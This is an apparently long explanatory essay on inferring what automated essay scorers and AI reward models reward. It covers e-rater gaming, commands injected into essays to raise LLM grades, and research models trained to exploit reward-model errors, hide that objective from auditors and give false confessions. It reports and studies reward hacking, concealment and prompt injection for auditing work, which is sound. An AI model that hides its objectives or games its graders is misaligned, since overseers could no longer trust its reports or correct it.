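Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell BABEL essays from real ones using e-rater's measurements. It sorted all 41,260 test essays correctly. They also ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, and according to the paper's table it flagged 90. Human readers had given nearly all of those a score of 1 or judged them impossible to score. BABEL essays were easy to catch because their vocabulary was so strange. On one measure of word rarity, their values did not overlap with those of real essays.

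Perelman replied that ETS had solved a problem that did not exist. A student could still pad an essay and memorise long words, and the detector would almost certainly miss it. Cahill and colleagues concede that an essay with only some nonsense in it would be harder to identify, though they doubt it would fool e-rater as well. They cite an experiment by Bejar and colleagues, who replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms and found that 80% to 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Neither side tested the case that matters most, a coached student who uses twenty or thirty memorised words and writes twice as much as she needs to.

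Real exams provide some evidence. E-rater gave GRE essays from mainland China much higher scores than human readers did, by more than half a point on one of the two tasks. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools there might be teaching students to memorise long passages, which e-rater would score highly but a human would recognise as slightly off the topic. But a study of such gaps in Wendler and Bridgeman's volume suggested that e-rater gave too little weight to grammatical errors and too much to length. Either explanation could produce the same scores, and exam records don't include what the students believed.

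Defenders of e-rater also dismissed BABEL's essays as "bad faith" writing. A commentator for the National Education Policy Center asked how a student could make a good-faith attempt to communicate with software that would not understand her. A stronger objection for an exam is that candidates have a lot to gain from exploiting the scorer, so somebody needs to check how well it works when they try.

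### Scorers built on language models

Large language models have made some of the old tricks useless. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tried them on a scorer that first used GPT-5 models to look for skills such as teamwork in short written answers, then applied a regression. They altered 545 answers and compared the new scores with the old ones on a 1-to-5 scale.

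| Change to the answer | Average score (originally 3.11) |
|---|---|
| A second copy of the answer | 2.82 |
| A summary of the scenario | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |

An earlier scorer, also built on a neural network, had given duplicated answers an extra 0.93 points on a six-point scale. A student who followed the 2001 advice would now lose marks, so her folk model would be wrong about the direction of the effect. The stock sentence helped slightly, but it is relevant to a question about teamwork. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that makes the test. The answers averaged only 54 words, so the results may not hold for long essays.

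Candidates evidently still believe that stock phrases work. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) includes an example of a memorised essay, with blanks for the topic, that opens with "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world".

The new scorers also have a weakness that nobody could have exploited in 2001. They take instructions in ordinary language, so a writer can put instructions in the essay. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports a test in which a command was inserted into 100 ninth-grade essays, which GPT-4.1 then graded using a simple prompt with no protection against such commands. The essays gained 6.43 points on average on a 27-point scale, and every one gained at least two. An investigator who saw students adding such commands could infer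 that the commands work, but would learn almost nothing about what kind of writing raises the score.

A scorer that is highly accurate on real answers can still accept fake ones. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) tested a scorer that was almost perfect on real answers (0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure). Before the researchers retrained it on fake answers, it accepted 6%, 19% and 44% of those produced by three gaming strategies.

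In *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026), the strategic users were language models. The researchers told them to give vague answers that might satisfy an automatic judge, such as calling Madrid the capital of Spain and then bringing up Barcelona. The judges still marked these answers as less correct. But they scored them much higher when they could award partial credit than when they had to choose between right and wrong, probably because a hedged answer is partly right.

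### What inviting adversaries adds

The 2001 writers made their predictions before they saw a score, whereas Peretti wrote to Facebook after his traffic had fallen. Search specialists also often explain a ranking after it has changed, when almost any theory can be made to fit. Recording predictions in advance also keeps a record of the failures. Fourteen of the 24 attempts to get an unfairly low score did not work, and outside a study hardly anybody would have heard of them, because people pass on tricks that seem to have worked.

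ETS could also test each prediction directly, and it could use the human grades to check whether a feature that raised the score raised it too much. The YouTube creators showed that the word "gay" could make a video lose its advertising, but they had no independent judgement of which videos deserved to lose it. Human grades are an imperfect benchmark, since the two readers in the challenge gave exactly the same grade only 52% of the time. They are still much closer to a scorer's objective than anything a Polish party could have compared its Facebook posts with.

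The main weakness of the challenge is that each essay combined several tricks. If an essay rambled, used long words and repeated itself, its high score could not show which of the writer's reasons was right. Walsh and Ivan isolated each trick by scoring the same answer with and without it, but they chose the tricks themselves, and no human graded the altered answers. A better study would ask outsiders to name one trick at a time and predict its effect, then have both the scorer and human readers grade each essay with and without it. Developers can search for a reward model's errors automatically, but testing how accurate people's folk models are requires predictions from the people themselves.

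## A language model taught invented beliefs about reward models

ETS had to ask the people who tried to fool e-rater what they believed about it, but researchers can choose a language model's beliefs. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a model a list of false claims about what reward models rate highly, then trained it with a reward they had written. They therefore knew both what the model, here the strategic user, believed and what the system rewarded, a combination nobody outside Facebook, Google or YouTube has had for those platforms.

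Once a reward model has learned to predict which answers people prefer, it scores many new answers written by the chatbot. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. Researchers call this process *reinforcement learning*. People never see most of those answers, so they can't correct the reward model's mistakes. If it gives an omelette recipe extra points for containing chocolate, the chatbot will learn to put chocolate in omelettes.

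### Fifty-two invented errors

The chocolate example comes from a list of 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. The researchers, mostly from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, invented the list. According to it, reward models like needless decimal places ("August has 31.0 days") and the population of any country an answer mentions, and they dislike answers that tell people with health problems to see a doctor. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a summary for general readers, points out that nothing links the 52 behaviours except the claim that reward models score them highly.

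Another Claude model then wrote 522,670 documents set in a world where researchers at Oxford had discovered these errors. They included paper abstracts, company memos and a food blogger's post about chocolate. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, on all of them. On multiple-choice questions about the documents, the trained model gave the correct answer an average probability of 90%, compared with 42% for the original model. Here, "belief" means this knowledge and the model's later tendency to act on it, without implying anything about an inner life.

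All these documents repeated a single list, and even the follow-up studies that confirmed the Oxford findings were invented. A person who had read half a million such articles would feel very well informed but would have only one source, like someone who hears a claim from ten people who all heard it from the same person.

### What the training rewarded

The team set aside five of the errors and trained the model to exploit the other 47. The five held-out errors were:

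- adding a rhyme about the task itself after a poem
- using a colour word in Spanish answers
- complimenting the user in Chinese answers
- leaving climate change out of discussions of the environment
- ending discussions of law by urging people to call 911 if they have witnessed a crime.

The model first learned by imitation. The researchers told it to get the highest score it could from a reward model, collected its answers, and removed the instruction and the model's planning notes. They dropped every answer that their checking software flagged as one where a held-out error could have occurred, including all the answers in Spanish. They then trained the model on the remaining answers, about 74,000 in total.

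Reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model followed. Another Claude model checked each answer for the 47 errors, and the answer earned points for the ones it contained. An answer lost many points if it mentioned reward models' errors, because one of the 47 was that reward models penalize doing so. The five held-out errors did not affect the score.

The team left out a real reward model because real ones penalise answers that contain these errors. The documents were therefore wrong about real reward models, but 47 of their 52 claims were true of the simulated one.

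### Rewarded, or only believed to be

Marks and colleagues measured the result with the *bias exploitation rate*, which is the number of answers that contain an error divided by the number that could have contained it. If the model writes 200 recipes and 60 contain chocolate, the rate for chocolate is 30%. The rate doesn't start at zero, because some recipes, such as those for brownies, normally include chocolate.

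| Stage | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After reading the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The documents alone changed little. The team had trained the model on them in a way that kept their content out of ordinary conversation. Once training began to reward the 47 errors, the rate at which the model exploited the other five rose by 28 percentage points, twice the increase for the 47. When the team repeated the training without the documents, the rate for those five reached only 20%. Most of the increase therefore depended on what the model had already learned about reward models.

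Suppose an outsider compares the model's answers before and after training and assumes that the reward favoured whatever became more common. If each behaviour followed the average for its group, she would be right about the 47 trained errors and wrong about the other five, which is about 90% correct. She could not tell from the answers which five conclusions were wrong. If she also assumed that the reward gave more weight to behaviours that increased more, she would conclude that it favoured those five, which include the extra rhymes, more on average than the errors it actually rewarded.

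She would have been right if she had been asking what the language model believed, which is all that behaviour reveals in the simple model of effort and payoff. The café owner could produce the same pattern by buying a consultant's checklist of 52 tips for the review site. If the owner tries 47, sees her café rise and adopts the other five on trust, her habits will be an excellent guide to the checklist but a slightly worse guide to what the site rewards.

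The five false beliefs probably survived because acting on them did not lower the language model's reward. A rhyme at the end of a poem neither earned nor lost points, so reinforcement learning did not discourage it. A real reward model would have given the rhyme a lower score, and with enough training the language model would probably have stopped adding it. False beliefs should therefore be a bigger problem for an observer when acting on them does not harm the person or model that holds them, or when there is rarely an occasion to act on them.

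### Other explanations for the held-out errors

The simulated reward model scored whole answers, so training could have reinforced a held-out error that appeared alongside a trained one. For example, a poem about France might quote the country's population, which earned points, and end with a rhyme about the poem itself, which didn't. Training would then have made both more likely. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they think that if the two kinds of error did tend to occur together, it was most likely because the model associated both with high scores from reward models. In that case, the model's beliefs would still be part of the explanation.

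A manual check also found that the filtering had missed a few training answers containing held-out errors. The team therefore ran a version without the imitation stage. Exploitation of the held-out errors still rose, so the missed answers can't have been necessary for the increase.

Another test used errors that the model had not seen in training. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models prefer a certain feature, such as blocks of computer code or the word "riveting". They then asked about a different article, such as one on solar panels, and checked whether the answer contained the feature, such as a pointless block of code. Some models copy anything they have just read about, so the researchers ran the same test with articles that attributed the preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English. The score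 was how much more often the feature appeared when the article attributed the preference to reward models. It was close to zero before the model learned to exploit errors and had risen by 11 percentage points by the end of training.

This result is harder to interpret than the one for held-out errors, because the score also rose, though by less on average, in models that had never seen the documents. The researchers couldn't explain why. Still, the result suggests the model had learned something more general than a list of habits. A creator does much the same when she reads about a new ranking signal and uses it in a video later that day, and the video is evidence of what she read.

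Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model whose weights anyone can download. They used the same documents but trained the model with a simpler method than reinforcement learning, using pairs of answers to teach it to prefer the one that exploits more errors. Llama also learned to exploit held-out errors more often. But when an article introduced new errors, Llama responded to them only slightly more if the article attributed them to reward models than if it attributed them to someone else, and the difference could have been chance.

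The Llama model may therefore have learned to do what the Oxford study described, rather than whatever it believes reward models like. Either would produce the held-out errors. Having the model read a retraction of the study would distinguish the two, because only a model aiming for what reward models like would have a reason to stop making these errors. Neither team tried this.

The replication also shows that an observer may see no sign of a model's belief in its behaviour. When the team trained Llama only to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited the five held-out errors less than before, although it had learned about them from the same documents. The team suspects that its filter had left in some answers where a held-out error could have occurred but didn't, and that these answers taught the model not to exploit those errors.

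### Four teams of auditors

Marks and colleagues then used their model in a game. Four teams of researchers, who knew nothing about its training, had about three days to find out whether anything was wrong with it. The organisers planned to show the teams one odd habit, the rhymes about the poem, and ask what caused it. The organisers had picked a held-out error, so it would have been wrong to answer that the training rewarded it.

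Three teams had the model's weights and a large sample of its training data, including the documents about Oxford, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts in the main collection. All three worked out that the model was exploiting supposed errors in reward models and identified at least 90% of the list. The fastest discovery took one person 90 minutes. The fourth team could only chat with the model through an ordinary interface. It spent more than 70 researcher-hours, found fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never identified the cause.

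That team was in the same position as someone studying a platform's users from outside. It noticed many strange habits in the model, but it couldn't rule out that the developers had trained the model to have them. Seeing the training data would have helped, because it contained no examples of some of those habits.

One team's failure is weak evidence about what outsiders can do. The team had neither the weights nor the data, and its members came from outside Anthropic. The missing data probably mattered more than the missing weights, since one of the successful teams never used the weights. Marks and colleagues also think the unsuccessful team could have succeeded by questioning the model cleverly enough.

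The successful teams solved the game by finding the source of the beliefs. For human users, this would be like discovering that every publisher with the same odd habit had attended the same Facebook webinar. That would explain the habit but wouldn't show whether the webinar was accurate. The auditors didn't have to work out which of the 52 behaviours had earned points. Recovering a reward from a trained policy is a separate problem.

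### Asking the model

Asking the model what it believes would be easier, and this often worked before the researchers trained it not to reveal its beliefs. When they asked why it named Python variables in an unusual style, it mentioned reward models' errors in 23% of its answers. It discussed them in 39% of its answers to a range of trickier questions. The reinforcement learning stage, which penalized such answers, reduced both rates to 3% or less.

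The finished model would still describe the Oxford study when asked about it by name, and could list all 52 errors. It had learned to hide only that these errors explained its own behaviour. People might do the same in interviews. A search specialist who won't say why a client's page is full of odd phrases may still talk freely about what they think makes Google rank a page highly.

The Llama version was harder to question. One technique is to have a model continue a passage that describes "the assistant" in the third person. This revealed information about the errors in 11.4% of attempts with the original model, but it almost never worked on Llama after concealment training.

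Direct questions can also produce false confessions. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked this model and the ordinary Llama it was built from a series of yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives. The trained model should truthfully have admitted something on eleven of the questions, and it did so on three. It also said that it had a secret objective to take over the world, which nobody had given it. When asked whether they aimed to do whatever they believed reward models rate highly, the ordinary model said yes and the trained model said no, so an auditor who believed their answers would have picked the wrong model.

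Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) did better in *Introspection Adapters* with a more elaborate method. They trained an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned, and developed it on hundreds of other models whose trained-in behaviours they knew. With the add-on, the replicated model described 16 of the 52 behaviours, up from two without it. None of its descriptions included the goal of getting high scores from reward models. Much like most YouTube creators and search specialists, an auditor would have learned about some of the inputs but not about the objective that connected them.

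### Fifty-six models with something to hide

How hard it is to get a model to reveal what it has learned depends heavily on how it learned it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. None of the 14 is a belief about what reward models favour, so AuditBench tests the methods an auditor would use on such beliefs more than the beliefs themselves.

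Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from example conversations that showed it. Before concealment training, the models trained on documents revealed their behaviour in about 51% of responses to probing questions, compared with about 9% for those trained on conversations. After the stronger form of concealment training, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

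An automated investigator, also a language model, then questioned each model and offered up to ten guesses about what it was hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58% of the time with the best additional tool. For models that had learned from examples and received the stronger concealment training, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

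People show a similar difference. A search specialist who read about Navboost in a court exhibit can name it and explain what it counts. One who learned which pages do well from years of client work may predict rankings just as accurately without being able to state a rule, like the participants in Kendall and Oprea's experiment. Folk models that come from experience are the more useful evidence, but they may also be harder for people to put into words.

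### Planted beliefs and natural ones

Marks and colleagues planted their model's beliefs by stating them explicitly in documents, and they warn that this probably made the model more likely to talk about its objective. A model that picked up a belief from many small hints in its training might have no explicit statement to repeat. The team also trained the model to conceal its objective, which developers would not normally do. This training makes the model harder to question than a natural case, while the documents make it easier, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

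It is also unclear how far such models hold the beliefs their makers intended. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models with trained-in secrets and found limited evidence that most of them did. A model may have learned only to give certain replies. Effects on tasks outside the training are better evidence of belief. For example, Cooney's team trained a model to act on a secret belief that the user was a woman, then asked it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery. The model used feminine forms in French, although it denied knowing the user's sex when asked. The held-out errors are the same kind of evidence, and they make it hard to argue that the model of Marks and colleagues learned only a set of replies.

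Models built for such tests can also be unusual in ways that affect the results. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that how easily researchers can interpret these models depends strongly on the training method. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* sampled text from smaller versions of AuditBench's document-trained models. About 15% of the samples mentioned the fictional AI system or company from the training documents, often when the prompt had nothing to do with AI. One of AuditBench's creators replied that the main results came from the larger Llama models, and disputed other signs of damage. But if the larger models do the same, the success rates for document-trained models overstate the success to expect in natural cases.

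Language models may in future acquire such beliefs without anyone planting them. Their training text includes research on the errors of real reward models, and by now it probably includes discussions of this experiment too. Some of that research concerns another company's reward model or an error that developers have since fixed. A model could therefore learn false beliefs about its own reward model, just as a café owner might pick up outdated advice about a review site, and anyone who inferred the reward from the model's behaviour would make the same mistake.

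## Inferring a reward model from the policy trained on it

Researchers can study a trained chatbot much more closely than they can study a newspaper editor. They can ask it the same question ten thousand times, and they sometimes have a copy from before it was trained on the reward model, which shows what it would have written without that training. They have no such baseline for an editor who already knows about Facebook. Under ideal conditions, comparing the two versions of the chatbot is enough to calculate how much higher the reward model scored one answer than another.

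### From odds back to reward

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to thicken soup. Answer A opens with "Great question!" and answer B opens with the instructions. The reward model gives them scores of *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>. If the chatbot gives answer A with probability *p* and answer B otherwise, its average score is *p·r*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *p*)·*r*<sub>B</sub>.

A chatbot that maximised this average would always give the higher-scoring answer. Developers usually don't want training to change a model that drastically, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from the *base model*, the version they started with. The penalty is a number β times the *divergence*, which measures how far the probabilities have moved. If the base model gives answer A with probability *p*₀, the divergence is

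*p*·ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*)·ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀))

This is zero when *p* equals *p*₀ and grows as they move apart. It plays the same role as the cost of effort in the earlier model of the editor and her outrage, and the solution works the same way. The slope of the average score minus the penalty is

(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) − β·[ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀))]

The part in square brackets is the change in A's *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds of A against B. Ideal training stops where the slope reaches zero, so the difference in reward then equals β times the change in log-odds.

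If β is 0.1 and training moves the odds of the compliment from 1:1 to 3:1, the reward model must have scored the compliment about 0.11 higher (0.1 × ln 3). If the odds were already 3:1 in the base model, the same finished chatbot would imply no difference in reward.

With any number of possible answers, the result is

π(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*)·exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

Here π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the base model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, π(*y*|*x*) is the same probability after training, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

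An outsider may not know β, just as an observer may not know how burdensome the editor finds outrage. If β was really 0.2, the compliment's reward advantage was 0.22. The ratio between two features' reward advantages doesn't depend on β. If another habit went from 1:1 to 9:1 in the same training, its reward advantage was exactly twice the compliment's, because ln 9 is twice ln 3.

The rescaling removes any bonus that the reward model gives equally to all answers to a prompt. If the reward model gave every answer to a question about soup five extra points, the chatbot would behave the same way. An observer can therefore compare rewards for two answers to the same prompt, but not for answers to different prompts.

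### Where the formula fails

The formula describes training that has run until the policy can't improve further. Real training often stops earlier, because it is expensive or because the developers are happy with the result. If they stop when the odds of the compliment are only 1.5:1, the formula gives a reward difference of 0.04 instead of 0.11. An observer with several snapshots from training could at least see that the odds were still rising.

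Developers also tend to combine several rewards. A model of human ratings might add 0.21 points for the compliment while a penalty for wordiness subtracts 0.10. The chatbot would then behave as if a single reward model had added 0.11 points for the compliment. The same problem arose with the outrage ranker and the comment ranker, where the editor's behaviour revealed only a sum. If the developers applied the rewards in separate stages, a snapshot of the chatbot between stages would help, since an observer could apply the formula to each stage.

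An observer can't tell what the training changed without the base model, which companies that sell access to a chatbot don't necessarily offer. Developers often build reward models from language models too, which adds to the risk of confusion. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on two families of language models, Gemma and Llama. It found that they scored words about agency and communion (roughly, personal achievement and ties to other people) differently, and that the underlying language models differed in the same way. A chatbot and its reward model could therefore share a preference because both were built from the same base model, even if the chatbot learned none of it from the reward model.

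The same paper treats the difference between two models' log-probabilities as an implied reward, but reports that very rare words make the raw differences hard to use. For example, a word that goes from one in a billion to one in a hundred million becomes ten times as likely, while one that goes from 10% to 50% becomes only five times as likely. The raw differences would rank the first word higher, although no reader would notice the change. The researchers therefore weighted the differences to highlight the words that gained or lost the most probability.

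The method fails more seriously on answers that never came up in training. Suppose the reward model gives two extra points to recipes written as sea shanties, and the base model writes one recipe in a million that way. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of a shanty by exp(20), or about 485 million, so the chatbot should write 485 shanties for every ordinary recipe. But reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. If training samples 100,000 recipes, there is a 90% chance that none of them is a shanty, in which case the chatbot will show no sign of the bonus.

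An auditor of the reward model would want to know about the shanties, since a policy trained for longer or from a different base model might produce them. Similarly, nobody noticed that E-rater overscored repeated paragraphs until someone submitted an essay that contained them.

### Explanations that no amount of data can separate

More data would fix only some of these problems. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) examines which rewards an observer can distinguish using various kinds of evidence, including demonstrations of expert behaviour and comparisons between pairs of behaviours. It shows that several different rewards often fit the evidence equally well, even with infinite evidence.

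How much this matters depends on how the observer wants to use the inferred reward model, which Skalse and colleagues also analysed. For example, the five extra points for every soup answer make no difference to somebody who wants to train another chatbot to choose between soup answers. But they would mislead a developer who used the average score to decide which subjects the chatbot handles badly.

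A second result concerns users who may not be good at getting what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) starts from the fact that behaviour depends both on what someone wants and on how they pursue it, while an observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose a chatbot nearly always opens with a compliment. The reward may have favoured compliments, and training worked. Or the reward may have penalised compliments, but a misplaced minus sign in the code made training minimise it. Or the reward may have ignored compliments, and the chatbot picked up the habit somewhere else.

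Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation of a user's behaviour isn't enough to identify the user's reward, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the true one. For example, negating the reward and assuming that the user tries to minimise it adds very little to the description. To infer the reward, the observer also has to assume something about how rational the user is, and behaviour alone can't justify that assumption.

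This result is a bigger problem for inferences about café owners than about chatbots. Nobody designed how café owners make decisions, but developers wrote the chatbot's training code and can check it for a minus sign. An outsider who can't see the code has to assume that training worked. Even the developers can't easily rule out the third explanation, which probably accounts for the rhymes that the model with planted beliefs added to its poems.

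### Rewards recovered from language models

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward from behaviour. Roboticists have used it for years, and several teams have recently tried it on language models. They trained a model on a reward they knew, tried to recover that reward from the model's answers, and checked the result.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | What the recovered reward had to do | Accuracy |
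|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | 70 million and 410 million | Tell toxic sentences from harmless ones | 84% and 89% |
| Bou and colleagues | 1 billion and 8 billion | Tell the trained model's answer from the base model's, after training for helpfulness | 73% for both |
| Beigi and colleagues | 7 billion | Agree with the true reward on which of two answers is better | 84–88% |

Guessing would give 50% on each of these tasks, but they are otherwise so different that the accuracies can't be compared.

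In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The rewards recovered from these models were good at identifying toxic sentences, slightly better than the original classifier. They were therefore not exact copies, which would have reproduced the classifier's mistakes. The researchers had also given the recovery method sentences already sorted into toxic and harmless ones, so it did not have to discover that toxicity mattered. Recovery would be harder for an auditor who had no particular objective in mind to test for.

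When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%. Joselowitz and colleagues reasonably present this as a way to detect bad training. The drop also means a failed recovery doesn't show whether the reward was strange or the chatbot hadn't learned it.

Their results also illustrate how different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The method produced a new candidate reward on each of its 60 passes through the data. Eight of the candidates classified sentences about equally well, but some gave toxic sentences large penalties while others gave harmless ones large bonuses. The researchers see this variety as a strength because a developer can pick whichever candidate suits the task, but it also makes the original reward harder to identify.

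*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, takes a more cautious approach and recovers a range of possible rewards instead of a single one. The method starts by treating every feature of the text as equally unimportant, then updates with Bayes' rule on pairs of answers, one from the trained model and one from the base model. If a feature's weight could still be almost anything at the end, the behaviour doesn't determine how much that feature matters.

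A perfect method might not have done much better than their 73% for helpfulness. In the soup example, the trained chatbot opens with a compliment 75% of the time and the base model 50% of the time. Somebody who knew the true reward would guess that the answer with the compliment came from the trained chatbot. She would be right for 37.5% of pairs and wrong for 12.5%. In the other half, both answers or neither would have the compliment, so she would have to guess at random. Her overall accuracy would be 62.5%.

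Bou and colleagues also used their method to flag text for which the recovered reward was unreliable. The reward's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.989 with how unusual the text was. This is unsurprising, because the method adds up weighted features, and the uncertainty of such a sum tends to grow as the features get further from their usual values. An auditor can still use the warnings, mostly to identify unfamiliar text, but can't use them to find errors in the reward for ordinary text.

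Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *IR³*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each of five existing reward models and collected answers from before and after training. They then trained a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer when it was mixed with four from the base model. Under the reward formula, the score that best separates the two kinds of answer is the reward, apart from its scale and a constant for each prompt, so they used the network's scores as the recovered reward.

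The recovered rewards ranked answers much as the true ones did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match). Nine in ten of the answers in the top tenth by true reward were also in the top tenth by recovered reward. Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. A judge compared the new models' answers with those of the original trained models and preferred the new models' answers 48% of the time, close to an even split.

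This is good evidence that the favourable case can be approximated in practice, at least for researchers who have the base model and tens of thousands of answers. But a recovered reward can agree with the original reward model on 86% of pairs and still miss what an auditor cares about. If the original gave extra points for chocolate in recipes, and one answer in a thousand was a recipe, a recovered reward that ignored chocolate would have almost the same correlation with the original as one that scored it correctly.

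The near-identical behaviour of the new models is also weaker evidence than it seems. DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of answers without building a separate reward, copied the original models slightly better. Evidently, one can reproduce the behaviour a reward led to without an explicit account of that reward. Beigi and colleagues accept that several rewards could lead to the same behaviour, and aim only to find one that explains how the behaviour changed.

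Their method does produce something more readable than a score. For a reward that had led a model to write overly long answers, it found 22 suspicious features in four groups: elaboration, restating the same point, needless caveats and padding with lists. But to identify these features, the researchers needed perhaps 100 to 500 answers already known to exploit the reward. The method can therefore explain an error somebody has noticed, but is less likely to find one nobody suspects.

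### A planted preference and its trace

All three teams wanted to recover a whole reward, but it is easier to look for one preference that the auditor planted. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) designed such a test in *Behavioral Canaries* to find out whether a company is training its models on customers' private documents after promising not to.

In their scheme, an auditor poses as a customer and uploads documents that contain a rare marker. She asks questions about them and gives slightly better ratings to answers that include an odd signature, such as a string of capital letters. If the company trains on her questions and ratings but leaves out the documents, the reward model cannot connect the signature with the marker. If the company includes the documents, the reward model can learn to score answers with the signature higher when the marker is present, and the chatbot may learn to produce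 the signature in those cases.

The researchers simulated this with small models on two tasks, answering questions and summarising meetings, and planted the signature in 1% of the training examples. When the marker was present, the reward models that were given the documents gave the signature an extra 0.48 points on the first task and 0.53 on the second. In the trained chatbots, the marker raised the log-probability of the signature by only 0.08 and 0.12, making it about 8% and 13% more likely. Nobody would notice increases that small by reading the answers.

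Chen and colleagues divide the second pair of numbers by the first and conclude that 17% to 23% of the preference survived. However, the first pair is measured in reward points and the second in log-probability. If the company multiplied every reward and β by ten, it would get the same chatbot, but the share would fall to about 2%. The percentage therefore has no meaning of its own, though the experiment does show that a clear preference in the reward model left a faint trace in the chatbot.

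The reward formula predicts a much stronger trace. The researchers set β to 0.01 or 0.04, depending on the training method. If other answers scored about the same with and without the marker, a preference of 0.48 and a β of 0.04 should have raised the signature's log-probability by 12, unless the signature became too common for its log-probability to rise that far. An observer applying the formula to the actual rise of 0.08 would have estimated the preference at 0.003, about 150 times too low.

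The formula already includes the penalty for leaving the base model, so that penalty can't explain the gap, although Chen and colleagues think the faint trace is consistent with it. Incomplete training is a more likely reason. Each chatbot went through the data once, few examples had the marker, and the models would hardly ever have written the signature without an instruction to do so. The researchers themselves warn that a signature can be so rare that the model never tries it, which leaves nothing to reward.

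The trace was still strong enough to be useful. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the innocent chatbots, the audit caught 67% of the guilty ones on the first task and 60% on the second. The first figure is quite uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 33% to 77%. An older technique, which checks whether a model has memorised a random string from a document, caught only 10%, no better than chance.

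A regulator would need to treat a positive result with care. If one company in ten broke its promise, then for every hundred companies audited, the test would correctly flag an average of 6.7 and wrongly flag nine, so most of the flagged companies would be innocent. The test also works only if the auditor's ratings make up a large enough share of the training data. When only 0.1% of examples carried the signature, the trace nearly disappeared.

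The auditor in this experiment also had a large advantage over someone studying an unfamiliar reward model, because she knew which signature to look for and what should trigger it. Someone without that knowledge would have to check thousands of possible habits, and with a 10% false-positive rate, hundreds of them would look like evidence of preferences the reward model doesn't have.

### Faint traces and exaggerated errors

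The faint trace seems to contradict the common worry that training exaggerates a reward model's errors, but Beigi's team found evidence for that worry. In one test, they trained a model on a proxy reward, then scored it with both the proxy and a better reward that stood for true quality. The proxy overrated the trained model by 1.86 points, or by 1.42 when they increased the penalty for moving away from the base model. The model had therefore gained partly by exploiting the proxy's mistakes, and it did so less when training kept it closer to the base model.

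Bou's team saw something similar when they trained a model on a reward recovered from too little data. The reward was meant to discourage toxic text, and the model learned to avoid toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and stopping abruptly. Rewards recovered from more data didn't have this effect.

Both outcomes are consistent with the reward formula. With β at 0.1, a reward difference of 0.11 moves the odds of the compliment from 1:1 to 3:1. With β at 0.02, the same difference moves them to 243:1, because dividing β by five raises the odds to the fifth power. A tiny error in the reward model can therefore affect almost every answer if training is long and the penalty is weak, while a much larger preference can have almost no visible effect if training is short or the behaviour is rare.

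How common a behaviour becomes is therefore a poor guide to how highly the reward model scores it. Whether the behaviour became more or less common is a more reliable guide, provided that the observer can compare the policy with the base model and the behaviour didn't spread for some other reason. Likewise, the evidence supported publishers' and search specialists' beliefs about the direction of a factor's effect better than their beliefs about its weight.

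Heavy training also destroys information about the weight. Suppose an observer samples 1,000 answers about soup and every one opens with a compliment. She can be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of answers do so, which makes the odds at least 332:1. If the odds were 1:1 before training and β is 0.1, the reward difference is at least 0.58. But it could also be 5, because the chatbot would still open its answers the same way.

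### What a model writes about its grader

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If a model writes that its grader probably rewards compliments, an auditor may be tempted to accept that statement without doing the mathematics.

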